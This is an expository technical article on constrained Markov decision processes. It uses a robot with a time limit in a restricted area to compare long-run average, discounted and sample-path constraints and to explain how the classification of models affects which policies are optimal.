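# Constrained Markov decision processes: limiting an agent's long-run behaviour, and the structural assumptions behind the guarantees

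## Markov decision processes, long-run averages and constraints

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions whose results are uncertain. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, collects a reward and moves at random to a next state. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent still seeks as much reward as possible but must keep one or more other quantities within fixed bounds. For instance, a network operator may want the highest throughput that keeps the average delay acceptable, and an airline may want the cheapest maintenance plan that keeps a component's failure rate below some threshold.

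Much of the theory concerns long-run behaviour, meaning averages over a run with no fixed end. The standard way to find the best rule of behaviour is to solve a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Whether the solution is right depends on which states the agent can reach and return to.

### States, actions and policies

A finite MDP has a finite set of states and, for each state s, a finite set of available actions. Taking action a in state s gives a reward r(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The initial state is drawn from a distribution β. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. If the past matters, the modeller must include the relevant information in the state, such as the time since a machine's last repair.

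Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, credits Bellman (1957) and Howard (1960) with introducing Markov decision processes, and gives the sale of a house as an example. The owner receives an offer every week and accepts or rejects it. A rejected offer cannot be accepted later, the next offer is uncertain, and the owner pays for upkeep each week the house remains unsold.

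A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it may use the whole history of the run and may choose at random. A Markov policy uses only the present state and the time. A stationary policy uses only the present state, so it can be written as a table of probabilities π(a | s), one for each action in each state. A deterministic policy is a stationary policy that always picks the same action in the same state.

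When reward is the only concern, a deterministic policy, the simplest kind, is enough. Kallenberg (2013) notes in *Derman's book as inspiration* that every finite MDP has a deterministic policy that earns the highest possible long-run average reward from every starting state. With constraints, a deterministic policy may not be enough.

### The running example

A robot works in a building with an Open area and a Restricted area, and starts in the Open area. The Restricted area gives a higher reward, but the robot may spend at most 25% of its time there. The example has three versions, which differ only in what the robot can do once it is in the Restricted area.

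| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | stay | Open | 1 | A, B, C |
| Open | cross | Restricted | 0 | A, B, C |
| Restricted | leave | Open or Restricted, with probability ½ each | 3 | A, B |
| Restricted | remain | Restricted | 3 | B, C |

In model A the robot has no choice inside the Restricted area. It tries to leave at every step and succeeds half the time, so it spends two steps there per visit on average. Model B also lets the robot choose to stay, for any length of time. In model C the robot can only stay, so once it crosses it never comes back.

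### The Markov chain behind a policy

Once the agent commits to a stationary policy π, no decisions are left, and the state moves from step to step as a Markov chain, that is, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chain's transition probabilities average over the actions that the policy might take:

Pπ(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Suppose that in model A, whenever the robot is in the Open area, it crosses to Restricted with probability p and stays put with probability 1 − p. From Restricted, it returns to Open or stays put, each with probability ½.

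Long-run behaviour depends on which states the chain keeps visiting. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definitions. A state is transient if an agent that starts there has a positive probability of never returning, and recurrent if the agent is certain to return. In a finite chain, the agent visits a transient state only a finite number of times. The recurrent states form one or more recurrent classes. Every state in a class is reachable from every other, and no path leads out of the class. Kallenberg calls such a class an "ergodic set".

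Which states are recurrent depends on the policy as well as the model. In model A, if p is above zero, Open and Restricted together form one recurrent class. If p is zero, Open is a recurrent class by itself and Restricted is transient, so a robot that starts in Restricted eventually leaves and never returns. In model B, the policy "stay in Open, remain in Restricted" has two recurrent classes of one state each, and the robot never leaves the state it starts in. In model C, any positive p makes Open transient. A robot that crosses with probability one in a thousand at each step takes a thousand steps on average to cross, and then stays in Restricted permanently.

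### Long-run averages and the occupation measure

Write Sₜ and Aₜ for the state and action at step t. The long-run average reward of a policy π is the limit of its expected reward per step:

g(π) = lim (1/n) · E[r(S₁, A₁) + r(S₂, A₂) + … + r(Sₙ, Aₙ)], as n → ∞

For a stationary policy on a finite model, this limit always exists, even when the probabilities do not converge. For example, if "leave" always succeeded in model A, a robot that crossed at every chance would alternate between the two areas. Its probability of being in the Restricted area would keep switching between 0 and 1, while its average share of time there would approach one half.

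Policies that change with time can prevent even the average from settling. In model B the robot could spend 10 steps in the Open area, then roughly 100 in the Restricted area, then 1,000 in the Open area, and so on, with each period ten times as long as the last. The share of time it had spent in the Restricted area would keep swinging between about 9% and 91%. To cover such cases, Kallenberg defines the average reward by the lim inf, the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning. The complication is harmless, because Kallenberg's 1983 monograph proves that if a policy's average behaviour approaches some pattern, even if only along a sequence of ever later times, then there is a policy whose averages converge to that pattern.

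The pattern in question is the occupation measure, which older works call the state-action frequencies. It records the long-run share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

x(s, a) = lim (1/n) · [P(S₁ = s, A₁ = a) + … + P(Sₙ = s, Aₙ = a)], as n → ∞

These numbers are never negative and add up to one. Their sum over the actions in a state, x(s) = Σₐ x(s, a), is the share of time in that state, and together these shares make up the steady-state distribution. The occupation measure is useful because it contains everything that a long-run average depends on. The average reward is simply

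g(π) = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

and the average of any other quantity has the same form. Each one is a linear function of x, which is why linear programming applies.

For a stationary policy the shares of time have to balance, since in the long run the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it:

x(s′) = Σₛ x(s) · Pπ(s′ | s) for every state s′, with Σₛ x(s) = 1

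In model A this means that the frequency of crossings out of Open, p · x(Open), equals the frequency of successful exits from Restricted, ½ · x(Restricted). The solution is x(Restricted) = 2p / (1 + 2p). With p = 1/10, the robot spends one sixth of its time in the Restricted area and five sixths in the Open area. The occupation measure is 3/4 for staying in Open, 1/12 for crossing and 1/6 for trying to leave Restricted. The average reward is therefore 3/4 · 1 + 1/12 · 0 + 1/6 · 3 = 1.25 per step.

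The balance equations have exactly one solution when the chain has a single recurrent class, and infinitely many when it has several. For the policy in model B that stays in Open and remains in Restricted, any division of time between the two areas satisfies the equations, including 75% to 25%, even though a robot that starts in Open never enters Restricted. When there are several classes, the true shares depend on the probability of ending up in each one from the given start. Transient states have a share of zero, but the agent's actions there may determine which class it ends up in.

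### The constrained problem

A CMDP adds m further quantities to the model. Each has an immediate cost cₖ(s, a) and a bound bₖ, and Cₖ(π) denotes its long-run average under policy π, which has the same definition as the average reward. The problem is then:

maximise g(π) over all policies π, subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ bₖ for k = 1, …, m

A policy that meets every bound is feasible, and a model may have no feasible policy at all.

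The robot's limit fits this form if each step in the Restricted area has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. The average cost over n steps is then the share of those steps spent in the Restricted area, so "at most 25% of the time in Restricted" means that the long-run average cost is at most 0.25, or x(Restricted) ≤ 0.25. Costs of 0 and 1 can also limit how often the agent takes a particular action. For a minimum share, the cost is −1 instead of 1, so "at least 10%" becomes an average cost of at most −0.1. Costs can also measure amounts, as in Kallenberg's example of a warehouse that minimises its total costs while keeping the average shortage of stock below a given number.

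Model A shows that a randomised policy can earn more than any deterministic policy that meets the constraint. The model has two deterministic policies. A robot that never crosses meets the limit but earns only 1 per step. A robot that crosses at every chance earns 2 per step but spends two thirds of its time in the Restricted area, far above the limit. Under the randomised policy with p = 1/10, the robot spends one sixth of its time there, which meets the limit, and earns 1.25 per step.

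The problem must also specify the starting distribution β. Without constraints, a single policy can be best from every starting state, but with constraints there is generally no such policy. In model C, a robot that starts in the Open area can meet the limit by never crossing, whereas one that starts in the Restricted area cannot meet it whatever it does. Kallenberg therefore fixes β in advance. He also warns that it is not obvious that a constrained problem has an optimal policy, and that an optimal policy, where one exists, need not be stationary. The maximum in the definition is therefore taken over all policies, including those that change with time or depend on the past.

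### Origins and early uses

The first constrained problems of this kind concerned machine maintenance. Derman (1963), in *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, looked for the maintenance rule that maximized the expected time between replacements, with bounds on the probability of replacement through certain undesirable states. *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment* studied a similar problem with a bound on the probability of failure in service. For equipment that ages, the best rule was a "randomized control limit rule", which is a threshold on wear with an element of chance, like the robot's random crossing, and it could be found by linear programming.

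Derman's book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes* (1970) gave the subject its general form, in a chapter on state-action frequencies that Kallenberg regards as the starting point for the study of constrained MDPs. Derman showed that the frequencies of any policy, however elaborate, are a weighted mixture of the frequencies of deterministic policies. In Model A, for example, giving "never cross" a weight of ¾ and "always cross" a weight of ¼ produces a Restricted share of ¼ · ⅔ = 1/6 and an average reward of ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 2 = 1.25, the same figures as for p = 1/10.

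Derman could solve the constrained problem for models in which every deterministic policy has only one recurrent class (unichain models). Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, a note of two pages, removed that restriction with the Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition principle, which splits a large linear program into smaller ones. They needed it because they had no explicit list of inequalities for the set of attainable frequencies, and without one, they wrote, "routine application of the simplex method is generally not possible". (The simplex method is the classic algorithm for linear programs.)

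Kallenberg supplied the missing inequalities in a 1980 thesis, which became the 1983 monograph, so that a single linear program covered the general case. In the monograph, Kallenberg acknowledges that Veinott had known the result in 1973, that the program's policy may have to change with time, and that computing it takes too many calculations for practical problems. Hordijk and Kallenberg published the method in a journal article, *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984), which also gives conditions under which a stationary policy is optimal.

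Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought together the theory for discounted and average costs, and for finite and infinite sets of states. Later authors have studied closely related problems under other names, including "steady-state control" and "steady-state policy synthesis".

Communication networks were an early application. Atia and colleagues cite Lazar's 1983 work on maximizing a network's throughput under limits on average delay. They also cite work by Boussemart and Limnios, from the early 2000s, on aircraft maintenance that keeps the long-run failure rate of components below a small threshold.

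In the early 1980s the Arizona Department of Transportation began to plan road repairs with a Markov model of how pavement wears under traffic and weather. According to *20/30 Hindsight*, a later account of the system, a linear program minimised the total cost of keeping the highway network at specified standards. Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982), in *A Statewide Pavement Management System*, put the first-year saving on the 7,400-mile network at 14 million dollars, almost a third of the state's preservation budget.

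## Choosing what to limit: averages, discounted totals or every single run

"At most 25% of the time in the Restricted area" can mean several things. Late steps may count as much as early ones, or less, and the limit may apply to every run or only to the average over many runs. Whoever writes the limit has to specify which reading is meant, because each gives a different constraint and, in some models, a completely different best policy.

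### Long-run averages and shares of time

The standard choice is the one in the definition of a CMDP, a bound b on the expected long-run average cost:

C(π) = lim (1/n) · E[c(S₁, A₁) + c(S₂, A₂) + … + c(Sₙ, Aₙ)] ≤ b, as n → ∞

The formula averages over the steps of a run and, through the expectation E, over all possible runs. If the running average never settles, a cautious version uses the lim sup, the highest level it keeps returning to.

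For limits on shares of time, Atia and colleagues use a lower and an upper bound. For a set L of states, they require

l ≤ Σ x(s) ≤ u, summed over the states s in L

where x(s) is the steady-state share of state s. In model A, for instance, "between 10% and 25% of the time in Restricted" holds for every crossing probability p from 1/18 to 1/6. In model C, no stationary policy meets this limit from the Open area, because the Restricted share is always either 0% or 100%.

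A long-run average is unaffected by any finite stretch of a run. In model B, the robot could cross at once, spend the next 10,000 steps in the Restricted area, then leave and never return, and its long-run share of time there would still be zero. This matters a great deal if 10,000 steps is most of the robot's working life, but hardly at all for a system that runs for years and does a little harm at each step.

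### Visits to states that the agent leaves for good

A transient state always has a long-run share of zero, so a limit on shares cannot control what the agent does there. Atia and colleagues limit the expected number of visits instead. For a state f that is transient under the policy, this number is

N(f) = P(S₁ = f) + P(S₂ = f) + P(S₃ = f) + …

N(f) is also the entry for f in the vector β′(I − Z)⁻¹, where β′ lists the starting probabilities of the transient states and Z holds the transition probabilities among them. The inverse equals I + Z + Z² + …, so N(f) adds up the chances of being in f at the start, after one step, after two steps and so on. As with shares, the sum of N(f) over a set of transient states must lie between l and u.

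In model C with crossing probability p, the matrix Z is the single number 1 − p, and the robot spends an average of N(Open) = 1/p steps in the Open area. The rule "at least 1,000 steps in Open, on average, before crossing" therefore means p ≤ 1/1000. Such limits suit preparation and one-off exposure. Atia and colleagues use them for an agent that must gather tools, fuel and supplies before moving to an island from which it cannot return. The limits do not restrict what happens after the agent has left, and they make sense only for states that it eventually leaves for good, since the expected number of visits to a recurrent state that the agent can reach is infinite.

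### Discounted totals

A discounted limit gives each step less weight than the one before. For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, it requires

D(π) = (1 − γ) · E[c(S₁, A₁) + γ · c(S₂, A₂) + γ² · c(S₃, A₃) + …] ≤ b

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so D(π) is a weighted average on the same scale as C(π). Many authors leave the factor out and divide the bound by 1 − γ instead. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.25 on the average becomes a limit of 25 on the discounted total. At this γ, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight and the first 300 carry 95%.

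Discounting also has an exact interpretation in terms of probability. Suppose that after every step the run ends with probability 1 − γ. The weight on step t is then the probability that step t is the last one, and D(π) is the expected cost of the last step. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) similarly interprets a related quantity, its discounted safety value, as the probability that an agent commits no violation before an episode of random length ends. For a task that really does end like this, after 100 steps on average when γ = 0.99, a discounted limit is the correct limit rather than an approximation.

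Discounted limits are also the usual choice in safe reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by trial and error under constraints. According to *Safe Score Matching* (2026), most methods that learn while acting solve a constrained problem of this form. A large part of the appeal is mathematical. The best policy for a discounted limit comes from this linear program:

maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), subject to

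- Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · β(s′) + γ · Σ x(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′
- Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ b
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

Here x(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The first condition requires the weight on each state to equal the contribution from runs that start there plus the contribution from transitions into it. The policy is π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ x(s, a), with any choice allowed in states of weight zero.

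The program is exact for every finite model, whatever its structure. For any stationary policy, the balance equations have a single solution, because the matrix I − γPπ is invertible whenever γ is below one. The term (1 − γ) · β(s′) ties the solution to the actual start, so the ambiguity of the undiscounted equations in model B disappears. Altman (1994) proved in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* that stationary policies are optimal for discounted constraints in general multichain models, even with a countably infinite set of states. By contrast, Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011) showed in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* that an agent with several expected long-run averages to satisfy may need to remember part of its past, even to come close to the best result.

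### What a discounted limit leaves out

Model C shows what can go wrong. The robot starts in the Open area, and the discounted program has three variables: the weights on staying, on crossing and on being in Restricted. They have to satisfy

x(stay) + x(cross) = (1 − γ) + γ · x(stay)

x(Restricted) = γ · x(cross) + γ · x(Restricted)

Crossing costs the robot one unit of reward at the step when it crosses and earns two extra units at every later step. For any γ above 1/3 this is worth it, so the best policy uses the whole allowance and x(Restricted) = 1/4. The second equation then gives x(cross) = (1 − γ)/(4γ). The weights add up to one, which leaves 3/4 for the Open area. The probability of crossing at each step is therefore

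p = x(cross) / x(Open) = (1 − γ) / (3γ)

With γ = 0.99 this is 0.01/2.97, or about 0.0034. The robot uses exactly its 25% discounted allowance and crosses after about 297 steps on average. It never comes back, so its long-run share of time in Restricted is 100%, four times the limit. The probability that it has crossed within 1,000 steps is about 97%.

A discount factor closer to one delays the crossing but does not prevent it. The table compares model C with model A, where the robot cannot get stuck. The same calculation for model A gives a crossing probability of (2 − γ)/(6γ) and a long-run share of (2 − γ)/(2 + 2γ).

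| Discount factor | Model C: crossing probability per step | Model C: average wait before crossing | Model C: long-run share in Restricted | Model A: long-run share in Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.037 | 27 steps | 100% | 28.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.0034 | 297 steps | 100% | 25.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.00033 | 2,997 steps | 100% | 25.04% |
| 0.9999 | 0.000033 | 29,997 steps | 100% | 25.004% |

In model A the discounted limit is a good substitute for the average and gets better as γ rises, but in model C it never improves. This is because solving the linear program gives a new policy for each discount factor, and in model C the new policy always crosses just late enough to stay within the limit. For any one policy, the discounted share still approaches the long-run share as γ tends to one. For example, the policy that crosses with probability 0.0034 has a discounted share of 25% at γ = 0.99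 and 97% at γ = 0.9999.

The same failure occurs in model B, which has no one-way door. The robot can leave the Restricted area whenever it likes, and it could keep to 25% for ever. The discounted program still gives the same policy as in model C, which is to cross with probability 0.0034 per step and then remain. If the robot left, it would have to cross again later, which takes a step without reward, so a single crossing with no return uses up the discounted allowance with the least lost reward. Atia and colleagues found the same problem in a larger simulation, where policies from discounted programs broke their steady-state limits at discount factors of 0.999 and 0.9999.

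### The case against discounting in reinforcement learning

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023) argued in *ACPO* that discounted costs push learning algorithms towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. They mainly criticised constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm for discounted limits that changes a neural-network policy in small steps. CPO has a bound on how much worse each new policy can be than the last. The bound subtracts a penalty that grows in proportion to γ/(1 − γ), and they proved that, measured in reward per step, the bound falls to minus infinity as γ approaches one. Setting γ very close to one therefore does not turn CPO's guarantee into a guarantee about averages.

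Average-constrained policy optimization (ACPO) works directly with long-run averages. It replaces the bound used in constrained policy optimization (CPO) with one that depends on how much the steady-state distribution shifts when the policy changes. If the old policy meets the limit and the change is small, the new policy can exceed the limit only by a small, known amount.

ACPO was tested on simulated tasks, each with one constraint. Two tasks required a point mass or a four-legged "ant" to run in a circle or gather objects. In the others, the agent controlled the traffic lights on a three-by-three road grid or some of the vehicles in a traffic bottleneck. The competing algorithms that used discounting had a discount factor of γ = 0.999. Each task had five training runs, with regular evaluations over ten test runs of 1,000 steps each. On gathering with the point mass, ACPO's average reward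 was 52.5% higher than CPO's and 36.1% higher than that of PCPO, a close variant. With the ant, the gains were 41.1% and 61.5%. ACPO also outperformed its competitors on the road grid and in the bottleneck, but it broke its own limit more often there than on the simpler tasks.

These results support the algorithm more than the warning about long-term safety. The percentages are gains in reward over CPO and PCPO, and Agnihotri and colleagues did not report that either broke the limit on the gathering tasks. Three other competitors, PPO, BVF-PPO and ATRPO, did break it when the ant was gathering. But ATRPO works with long-run averages, so discounting alone does not explain the failures. The test runs were also too short to catch a slow failure. At γ = 0.999 the robot in model C waits almost 3,000 steps on average before it crosses, so nearly three quarters of 1,000-step runs would look safe.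 The theory behind ACPO also assumes an ergodic model, in which the agent keeps visiting every state under every policy. None of the three robot models is ergodic, because in each the robot can choose never to cross.

Later work has mostly accepted the argument and concentrated on methods for averages. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), which includes ACPO as a chapter, repeats the case against discounted costs. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) lists recent methods for average limits, from small models with a table of states to general parametrised policies. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) cite Agnihotri and colleagues for the point that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on the average. Their own algorithm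 covers some models in which a policy can have several recurrent classes.

### How far a discounted limit can be trusted

Discounting can still be a sound way to compute a policy for an average limit if the discount factor suits the model. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, use the inequality

|D(π) − C(π)| ≤ (1 − γ) · H

where H is the policy's bias span. The bias of a state is the total extra cost, above the long-run average rate, that the agent can expect if it starts there. The span is the difference between the highest and the lowest bias. In model A, the best discounted policy for γ = 0.99 has a span of about 1.5, so the two measures can differ by at most 1.5 percentage points. The actual gap is 0.4 points. In model C the policy that crosses with probability 0.0034 has a span of 297, and the inequality allows a gap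 of 2.97. Since a share cannot be off by more than 1, that is no restriction at all.

Wei and colleagues turn the inequality into a rule for choosing γ. Besides H, now taken as an upper bound for all deterministic policies, the rule needs a bound B on the expected time before the agent reaches a recurrent state. For an acceptable error ε they set

1 − γ = ε / (16 · (B + H))

In model A both H and B are 2, so an error of one percentage point requires a discount factor γ of about 0.99984. If the limit must hold exactly, the method also tightens the bound slightly and moves γ closer to one, by an amount that depends on ζ, a lower estimate of the slack that the safest policy leaves. With ζ = 0.25, as in model A, γ rises to about 0.999995. The full result concerns learning from simulated samples and needs an additional assumption about variance.

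The rule also works for model C. Wei and colleagues have the agent draw one deterministic policy at the start of the run and keep it for ever, rather than randomise at every step. Model C has only two such policies, "cross at once" and "never cross", and both have a small bias span. A robot that draws "cross at once" with probability 0.2525 uses the same 25% discounted allowance as before, but its expected long-run share of time in the Restricted area is 25.25% instead of 100%. However, in about a quarter of runs, the robot spends all its time after the first step in the Restricted area.

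### Limits that hold in every single run

When different runs can end up in different places, an expected average of 25% can be far from the share in any one run. Suppose the robot in model C crosses at the first step with probability ¼ and otherwise never crosses. Its expected long-run share is exactly 25%, but three quarters of runs have a share of 0%, and the other quarter violate the limit with a share of 100%.

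The sample-path constraint rules this out. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, require the time average to stay within the bound with probability one:

P( lim sup (1/n) · [c(S₁, A₁) + c(S₂, A₂) + … + c(Sₙ, Aₙ)] ≤ b ) = 1, as n → ∞

The objective is still the expected average reward, but the limit no longer involves an expectation over runs. A run with a low cost therefore cannot make up for a run with a high one.

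In many models, a limit on the average and a limit on almost every run are equivalent. Under a stationary policy with a single recurrent class, the law of large numbers gives almost every run the same long-run share of time in each state. In model A, a robot with p = 1/10 spends one sixth of its time in Restricted, both on average and in almost every run. When a policy has several recurrent classes and chance decides which one the agent enters, the policy can meet the limit on average but break it in some runs. Ross and Varadarajan also showed that, in communicating models, stationary policies can come as close as desired to the best reward under a sample-path constraint, provided some policy meets the constraint.

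Brázdil and colleagues explain the difference with a file-hosting service. Each user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB per second. The expected speed is 416 kB per second, which is useful to the operator, who serves many users at once. But no user gets that speed, and someone downloading a file cares about the chance of a fast connection.

A limit can also apply to most runs, which is stricter than limiting only the average but looser than limiting every run. In *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015) maximise an expected average while requiring a limit to hold with at least a chosen probability. One example is an investor who wants the highest expected return with at least a 95% probability of making no loss in the long run. Another is a firm that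 mails catalogues to its customers and wants to keep the frequency below some level, either in almost every case or in 95% of cases. With several limits, the modeller must decide whether all of them must hold together in the same 95% of runs, or each one separately in its own 95%. Most versions can be solved in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model and the number of limits, but when several limits have separate probabilities, the time grows exponentially with the number of limits.

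In model C, a robot that crosses with total probability q earns 1 + 2q per step on average in the long run. The choice of limit therefore fixes how much reward it can collect:

| Limit on Restricted | Best policy from Open | Expected long-run reward per step | Runs with a share above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds in almost every run | Never cross | 1 | None |
| Holds in at least 95% of runs | Cross at the first step with probability 1/20, otherwise never | 1.1 | 5% |
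| Expected average at most 25% | Cross at the first step with probability 1/4, otherwise never | 1.5 | 25% |
| Discounted share at most 25%, γ = 0.99 | Cross with probability 0.0034 at every step | 3 | 100% |

The discounted policy earns the most in the long run only because, in the long run, nothing restrains it.

Even a sample-path constraint concerns the long run, so a robot in model B could spend 10,000 steps in the Restricted area and still meet it. Where a single bad step is unacceptable, the limit has to apply at each step. *Safe Score Matching* requires the safety condition to hold at every step, arguing that a discounted limit adds up costs over starting states and runs, so individual runs can break the condition even under the best policy. For the robot, this would mean never entering the Restricted area, so it would lose its 25% allowance.

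### The starting state

In model A, the starting distribution β does not affect the long-run share as long as p is fixed, because the effect of the robot's starting state soon fades. It does affect the discounted share, so a policy that meets a discounted limit from one starting state may break it from another. For γ = 0.99, the best discounted policy gives a discounted share of exactly 25% when the robot starts in Open. If the robot starts in Restricted and follows the same policy, the share is about 26.5%, which is over the limit.

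In model C the start matters for every kind of limit. Suppose the robot begins in Restricted with probability 20% and in Open otherwise. The runs that begin in Restricted stay there, so they account for 20 of the 25 percentage points that the expected average allows. Because this average is taken over β, safe starting points can compensate for unsafe ones, and the robot can still meet the limit if it crosses in at most one sixteenth of the runs that begin in Open. It cannot meet a sample-path constraint, because the fifth of runs that begin in Restricted violate it whatever the robot does.

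If that is not acceptable, the modeller can impose a separate limit for each starting state, but then there may be no feasible policy. Yu and colleagues fix one starting state and also assume that some optimal policy has the same average reward and cost from every state. Such an assumption can exclude a lot. In Model C, for example, a robot that starts in Restricted has a share of 100% there, while one that starts in Open and never crosses has a share of 0%.

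### Matching the limit to the task

Limiting the expected average makes sense when someone bears the combined effect of many runs or machines, such as a fleet's energy use or the load on a network. The owner of a hundred robots may not mind if 25 of them are always in the Restricted area, provided the other 75 never are. If the limit protects the people near a particular robot, the right choice is a sample-path constraint or a limit that holds in a stated share of runs. These limits lower the reward wherever the robot could otherwise risk an irreversible move.

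Lower bounds on shares suit duties, such as a patrol that must keep returning to certain places. Limits on visits suit anything that has to happen before a point of no return. Discounting is appropriate when the task may end at any moment, or when early costs are worse than late ones. It is also the easiest option to compute, and the only one here that doesn't require considering which states the agent can return to.

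A designer who uses discounting for convenience but wants a long-run limit can easily test the finished policy. In a finite model with known probabilities, the designer only needs to find the policy's recurrent classes, the probability of ending up in each, and the share of time the agent spends in each state once there. For the robot in model C, this calculation gives 100%.

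## Classifying the model: ergodic, unichain, communicating, multichain

Finding the recurrent classes of one fixed policy is easy, but a planner who has not yet chosen a policy needs to know which recurrent classes any available policy could produce, and this can be much harder to work out. The standard classification sorts models by how much their structure restricts these possibilities, and every method for limiting long-run behaviour depends on some classification of this kind.

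### The classes and how they nest

A finite MDP is

- ergodic if every stationary policy makes all the states one recurrent class
- unichain if every deterministic policy has exactly one recurrent class, with or without transient states besides
- communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, which may differ from one pair of states to the next
- weakly communicating if it consists of a communicating set of states plus states that are transient under every policy
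- multichain if it is not unichain, so that at least one policy has two or more recurrent classes.

The ergodic and unichain conditions must hold under every policy, including policies nobody would want to use. A model is communicating as long as, for any two states, some policy can get from the first to the second.

The unichain definition is stated only for deterministic policies, but it covers randomised ones too. Suppose a randomised policy had two recurrent classes. If the agent kept just one of the policy's actions in each state, it still could not leave either class, so the resulting deterministic policy would also have at least two recurrent classes.

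Every ergodic model is both unichain and communicating, and every communicating model is weakly communicating. Every unichain model is also weakly communicating, because a model that is not weakly communicating must be multichain. Such a model has two states i and j, each recurrent under some policy, such that the agent can never get from i to j. i's recurrent class cannot overlap with j's, since a shared state would give the agent a route from i to j. The agent can therefore follow one policy in i's class and the other in j's, and this combined policy has two recurrent classes.

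The running example has at most four deterministic policies, so a table can list all their recurrent classes. A dash means the model lacks one of the actions.

| Policy | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Open, leave Restricted | {Open} | {Open} | – |
| Cross from Open, leave Restricted | {Open, Restricted} | {Open, Restricted} | – |
| Stay in Open, remain in Restricted | – | {Open} and {Restricted} | {Open} and {Restricted} |
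| Cross from Open, remain in Restricted | – | {Restricted} | {Restricted} |

None of the three models is ergodic. Model A is unichain and communicating. Model B is communicating, since the robot can always get from one area to the other, but it is also multichain, because one of its four policies has two recurrent classes. Model C is not even weakly communicating. The robot cannot get from Restricted to Open, and Open is not transient under every policy, because a policy of staying there makes it recurrent.

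Small changes can move a model from one class to another. Without the action "stay", model A would be ergodic. Model C without "stay" would be unichain but not communicating, because the robot would have to cross at its first step and could never return. If the robot in model B started at a loading dock that it had to leave and could never re-enter, the model would be weakly communicating but neither communicating nor unichain.

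The starting state and the limit also affect how a model is classified. A constrained problem fixes the start, so the modeller can drop any state that the agent cannot reach from there. If the robot in model C starts in Restricted, only that state is left, and a model with one state is ergodic. A limit of zero can also let the modeller drop states. *Steady-State Policy Synthesis for Verifiable Control* (Velasquez, 2019) deletes forbidden states before planning, along with any state from which every policy leads to a forbidden one. If the robot in model C may spend none of its time in Restricted, only the Open area remains, with the single action "stay".

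### One word, several meanings

Authors do not use these names consistently. *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2019) calls a model unichain if, under each policy, every state is reachable from every other. Most authors would call that ergodic. Model A is unichain in the usual sense but not under this paper's definition.

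They make this assumption for discounted rewards. For average rewards, they instead assume that one state is recurrent under every stationary policy, so that the average reward does not depend on the starting state. Taken literally, this is not enough, because in model C, Restricted is recurrent under every policy, yet a robot that never crosses earns 1 per step if it starts in Open and 3 per step if it starts in Restricted. The assumption is enough if the agent is also certain to reach the state that is always recurrent, wherever it starts.

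Velasquez treats "ergodic" and "unichain" as two names for the same property, and says that checking it is NP-complete (roughly, that no known method is fast on every model). The claim comes from Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, whose result is about the unichain condition in its usual sense. Checking whether every policy makes all the states one recurrent class is much easier. Feinberg and Yang (2008), in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*, report that Kallenberg found a fast test for it in 2002. The confusion may come from Tsitsiklis stating the unichain condition as "a single ergodic class", which here means a single recurrent class and need not contain every state.

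"Multichain" is also ambiguous. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) uses it for the class that contains all the others, and requires only that some policy have one or more recurrent classes. Every finite model has such a policy, so model A is multichain in this sense. *Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) points out that "recurrent state" can also mean two things, either a state that is recurrent under a given policy or one that is recurrent under all policies.

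### Who assumes what

The strictest assumption appears in Akshay, Bertrand and colleagues (2013), in *The steady-state control problem for Markov decision processes*. They look for a policy that gives the states exactly a target distribution, and they want the probabilities themselves to converge, not just their averages over time. They therefore require every deterministic policy to produce a chain that is aperiodic as well as having all its states in one recurrent class. (In an aperiodic chain, returns to a state do not have to come at multiples of some number of steps greater than one.)

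Their proof also needs the steady-state distribution to change smoothly with the policy. To show how this can fail, they use a model with the same structure as model C. As the crossing probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the long-run share of the second state stays at 100%, but in the limit the agent never crosses and the share drops to zero. *Fast Mixing Steady-State Control in Markov Decision Processes*, presented at ICML in 2026, also assumes an ergodic model.

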